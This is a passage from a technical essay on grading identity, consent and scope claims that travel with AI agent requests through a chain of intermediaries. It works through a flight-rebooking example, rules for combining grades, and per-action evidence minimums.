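| 2 | Somebody checked her identity, in person or remotely | She approved limits for this task | The signer also compared it with terms that the party issuing the permission had signed |
| 3 | The identity provider has a binding relationship with her, as an employer does | She approved this exact act | (not used) |

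Each signer also marks every claim as direct or relayed.

Suppose Ana is travelling for work and uses her **company login**. Her employer's page shows booking QX7P2M, Friday and the $300 limit, and she approves them. The employer's server then signs a token containing those terms. Companies that handle the request later can narrow the terms but not widen them. The airline has agreed to accept such tokens.

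Now suppose she instead signs up for the assistant with an email address and pastes in an **API key** that the airline issued to her employer. The key gives access to all of the employer's bookings, and the platform passes it on with the task.

The single letters in this table follow the caller-ID tests, with each company's direct business partner counted as its customer:

| Signer | Company login: letter | Company login: scales | Pasted key: letter | Pasted key: scales |
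|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | A | P3 relayed, G2 relayed, U2 direct | B | P1 direct, G0 direct, U1 direct |
| Router | B | U1 direct | B | U1 direct |
| Booking company | B | P3 relayed, G2 relayed, U2 direct | B | P1 relayed, G0 direct, U1 direct |
| Gateway | B | P3 relayed, G2 relayed, U2 direct | B | P1 relayed, G0 direct, U1 direct |

The airline deals with the gateway, which gives both requests a B. On the separate scales, the two requests differ in every component. If the platform's letter also reached the airline, the airline would see an A for the login and a B for the key. But the login would still get an A if the token had no price limit, because the telephone tests cover only the customer and her right to the booking.

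The router handles text and has no evidence about who Ana is, so it leaves out P and G. Writing P0 would be wrong, because P0 means that nobody has checked her identity.

With the pasted key, the platform still gets Ana's typed instruction directly from her and could pass it on. That would be useful evidence of what the account holder wanted, but it wouldn't show that she had any right to change the booking.

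Even a good grade like U2 covers only the terms in the token, not a refund condition that the platform had already dropped. The grades also don't measure how well the booking agent chooses flights. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps claims about reliability in a separate document from claims about identity and authority, which seems right, since an agent's past performance isn't evidence that Ana approved anything.

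Vectors of Trust allows a component to appear more than once with different values, so the gateway could write its grades for the company login as `P3.Pr.G2.Gr.U2.Ud`, with "r" for relayed and "d" for direct.

### Rules for combining grades

Hassan (2026), in *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, has the service check that no handover in a chain widens the permission, and reject the whole chain if any handover does. Applying the same idea to grades is an extension, and it suggests two rules:

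- A company may not raise a claim that it relays.
- A chain is no stronger than the weakest claim that the decision needs.

With the pasted key, the platform reports P1. If the gateway changes that to P3, it breaks the rule against raising claims. The airline can detect the change only if it also receives the platform's signed P1.

The rule shouldn't prevent a company from adding evidence. The booking company might confirm directly with Ana's employer that she works there. It could then sign a new claim and attach the employer's answer, without changing the platform's P1. Similarly, Hassan requires a new chain with fresh consent for a wider permission.

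A gateway can also do harm by lowering a grade, as it might with requests from a rival's customers. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) lists the downgrading of trust signals as a threat. Attaching the original claim helps here too, because the airline can see both grades.

The last four words of the weakest-claim rule are necessary. The router provides no P, so if the airline took the lowest P among all the companies in the chain, it would have no claim about Ana, even though her employer had properly identified her. The router doesn't have to identify Ana, but the airline does need to know whether a router could have changed the flight. The comparison behind U2 checks this if the token specifies the day.

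The rule also requires an ordered scale with shared definitions, so taking the lower of two P grades from different schemes would be meaningless. Richer and Johansson warn services not to assume that a 2 is better than a 1, or that it meets all the requirements for a 1, unless the grades are defined that way.

Even a correct minimum makes long chains look too good. Suppose each of four relays reports a claim correctly 97% of the time (an invented figure) and their errors are independent. The chance that all four are correct is

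0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.885

or about 89%. Out of 10,000 requests, roughly 1,150 would contain at least one wrong report, compared with 300 for a single relay.

The companies' errors might not be independent, since several of them could use the same faulty software. The chain would be correct between 88% of the time, if no two companies ever made a mistake on the same request, and 97% of the time, if all four always made their mistakes on the same requests. Assuming independence therefore gives a result close to the worst case.

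The best remedy is to rely on fewer relays. If the gateway attaches the employer's signed token, the airline can read P3 and G2 from the employer itself. The companies in between could still lose the token, but the airline would notice if they misreported it.

Grades also need dates, because Ana's P3 stops being true if she leaves her job. Liu, Zhu and colleagues recommend setting a maximum age for evidence of consent and asking the user again after that. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) would also reduce an agent's authority when the evidence or assumptions behind a claim stop applying. That would respond to Ana's departure sooner than an expiry time would, provided somebody reports it to the system.

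### How much evidence each action needs

Under NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, an organization considers what an intruder could do as each kind of user, rates the harm as low, moderate or high, and chooses levels for identity proofing, authentication and federation accordingly. The three levels don't have to match, and they can differ between actions within one service. In NIST's example, a person might need a level 2 login to view the status of a dam and a level 3 login to change its flow.

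Hassan sorts agents' actions into three classes: reading, writing that has the same effect if repeated, and consequential actions whose effect may change if repeated. By default, the service infers the class from the request's HTTP method, which is overly cautious for many harmless requests. In Hassan's survey of a catalogue of telephone-network interfaces, 57 of 138 POST operations had names suggesting that they only read data, but the default classed them as consequential.

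It can also err in the other direction. Cancelling Ana's booking twice has the same effect as cancelling it once, so a cancellation sent with the DELETE method would be placed in the middle class, even though she would lose her seat. A service can publish a signed list that corrects such cases, and an airline would want to include cancellations.

For Ana's airline, reasonable minimums might look like this. The numbers are again an illustration.

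| Action | Minimum | With the company login | With the pasted key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a public fare page | None | Accept | Accept |
| Move Ana to Friday for $280 | P2, G2, U2 | Accept | Ask Ana to confirm in the airline's own app |
| Pay a refund into a new bank account | P2, G3, U2 | Ask Ana to approve the exact payment | Refuse until Ana logs in and approves it |

The airline shouldn't ask for grades when an agent requests a public page, because it doesn't need them. Richer and Johansson point out that knowing someone has passed a strict identity check reveals something about them, even without a name.

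The minimum for a refund is higher because money sent to the wrong account may be hard to recover. NIST lists changing a direct deposit location among the actions that call for level 2 identity proofing. The table requires P2 for a similar reason, though P2 isn't the same as NIST's level 2.

When the grades aren't enough, the airline can collect its own evidence. If Ana confirms the Friday flight in the airline's app, the airline gets her approval directly instead of relying on the four companies. Confirming takes her some time, so the airline should ask for it only when a request needs it.

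### Objections to grading

Sceptics can reasonably say that services will reduce any scale to pass or fail. A service has to accept or refuse a request, and Sharif makes the comparison a single test. The history of Vectors of Trust also gives this objection some support. IANA's official registry, *Vectors of Trust (VoT)* (2018), still lists only the original four components and hasn't changed since October 2018. That is weak evidence of limited uptake, because organizations can use the standard without registering anything new.

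But a separate pass mark for each action is still better than a single one for all actions. With separate scales, the airline can also see what is missing. A request with P3 and G1 needs Ana's approval, while one with P1 and G2 needs a better identity check. Liu, Zhu and colleagues propose that a service refusing a request should state which permissions and conditions the agent needs and whether the user must consent, so that the agent can get them and try again. They also advise services to reveal no more than necessary, because an attacker can read the same instructions. Many services will probably still use a simple threshold, which is a good reason to keep the number of scales small.

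Scales that grade the company or its software are more likely to put small operators at a disadvantage. Under Sharif's ladder, an operator that issues its own credentials gets L0 unless the service specifically trusts it, and L4 requires a manual audit that a booking company with 50 customers may not be able to afford. Drake's registry tiers create a similar problem for operators that run their agents on rented servers.

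Grades for a request can be fairer, because a small booking company that attaches the employer's token can deliver the same P3 and G2 as a large one. NIST tells organizations to consider legitimate users whom their checks would shut out, and it lets organizations substitute other protections for requirements they can't meet, but this helps only if services follow the advice. The airline still has to decide whose signatures to accept, and it may prefer signers it knows. The agent proposals are only months old, so there is no record yet of how small operators would fare.

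Inflation is the hardest objection to answer, because caller ID shows that companies do give false A's, and more scales give them more chances. Sharif distinguishes a claim, which is only as good as the party making it, from evidence that others can check. That distinction suggests where inflation would do the most damage:

| Claim | Can the airline check it? |
|---|---|
| P3: the employer knows Ana | No, it can verify who signed the claim but can't see the employer's records |
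| G2: Ana approved Friday and $300 | Partly: it can read the terms in the token, but it relies on the employer for her approval |
| U2: the request matches those terms | Yes, by comparing the two |
| "Direct": the signer saw this itself | Rarely |

The airline should therefore check U2 itself and give little weight to a G2 without a token. For valuable requests, it can also make Ana prove that she holds her login key, as NIST's highest federation level requires, so that a false statement from a login service isn't enough by itself. P and claims of direct knowledge depend on records that only the signer can see, so they would still need auditors and penalties, as caller ID does.
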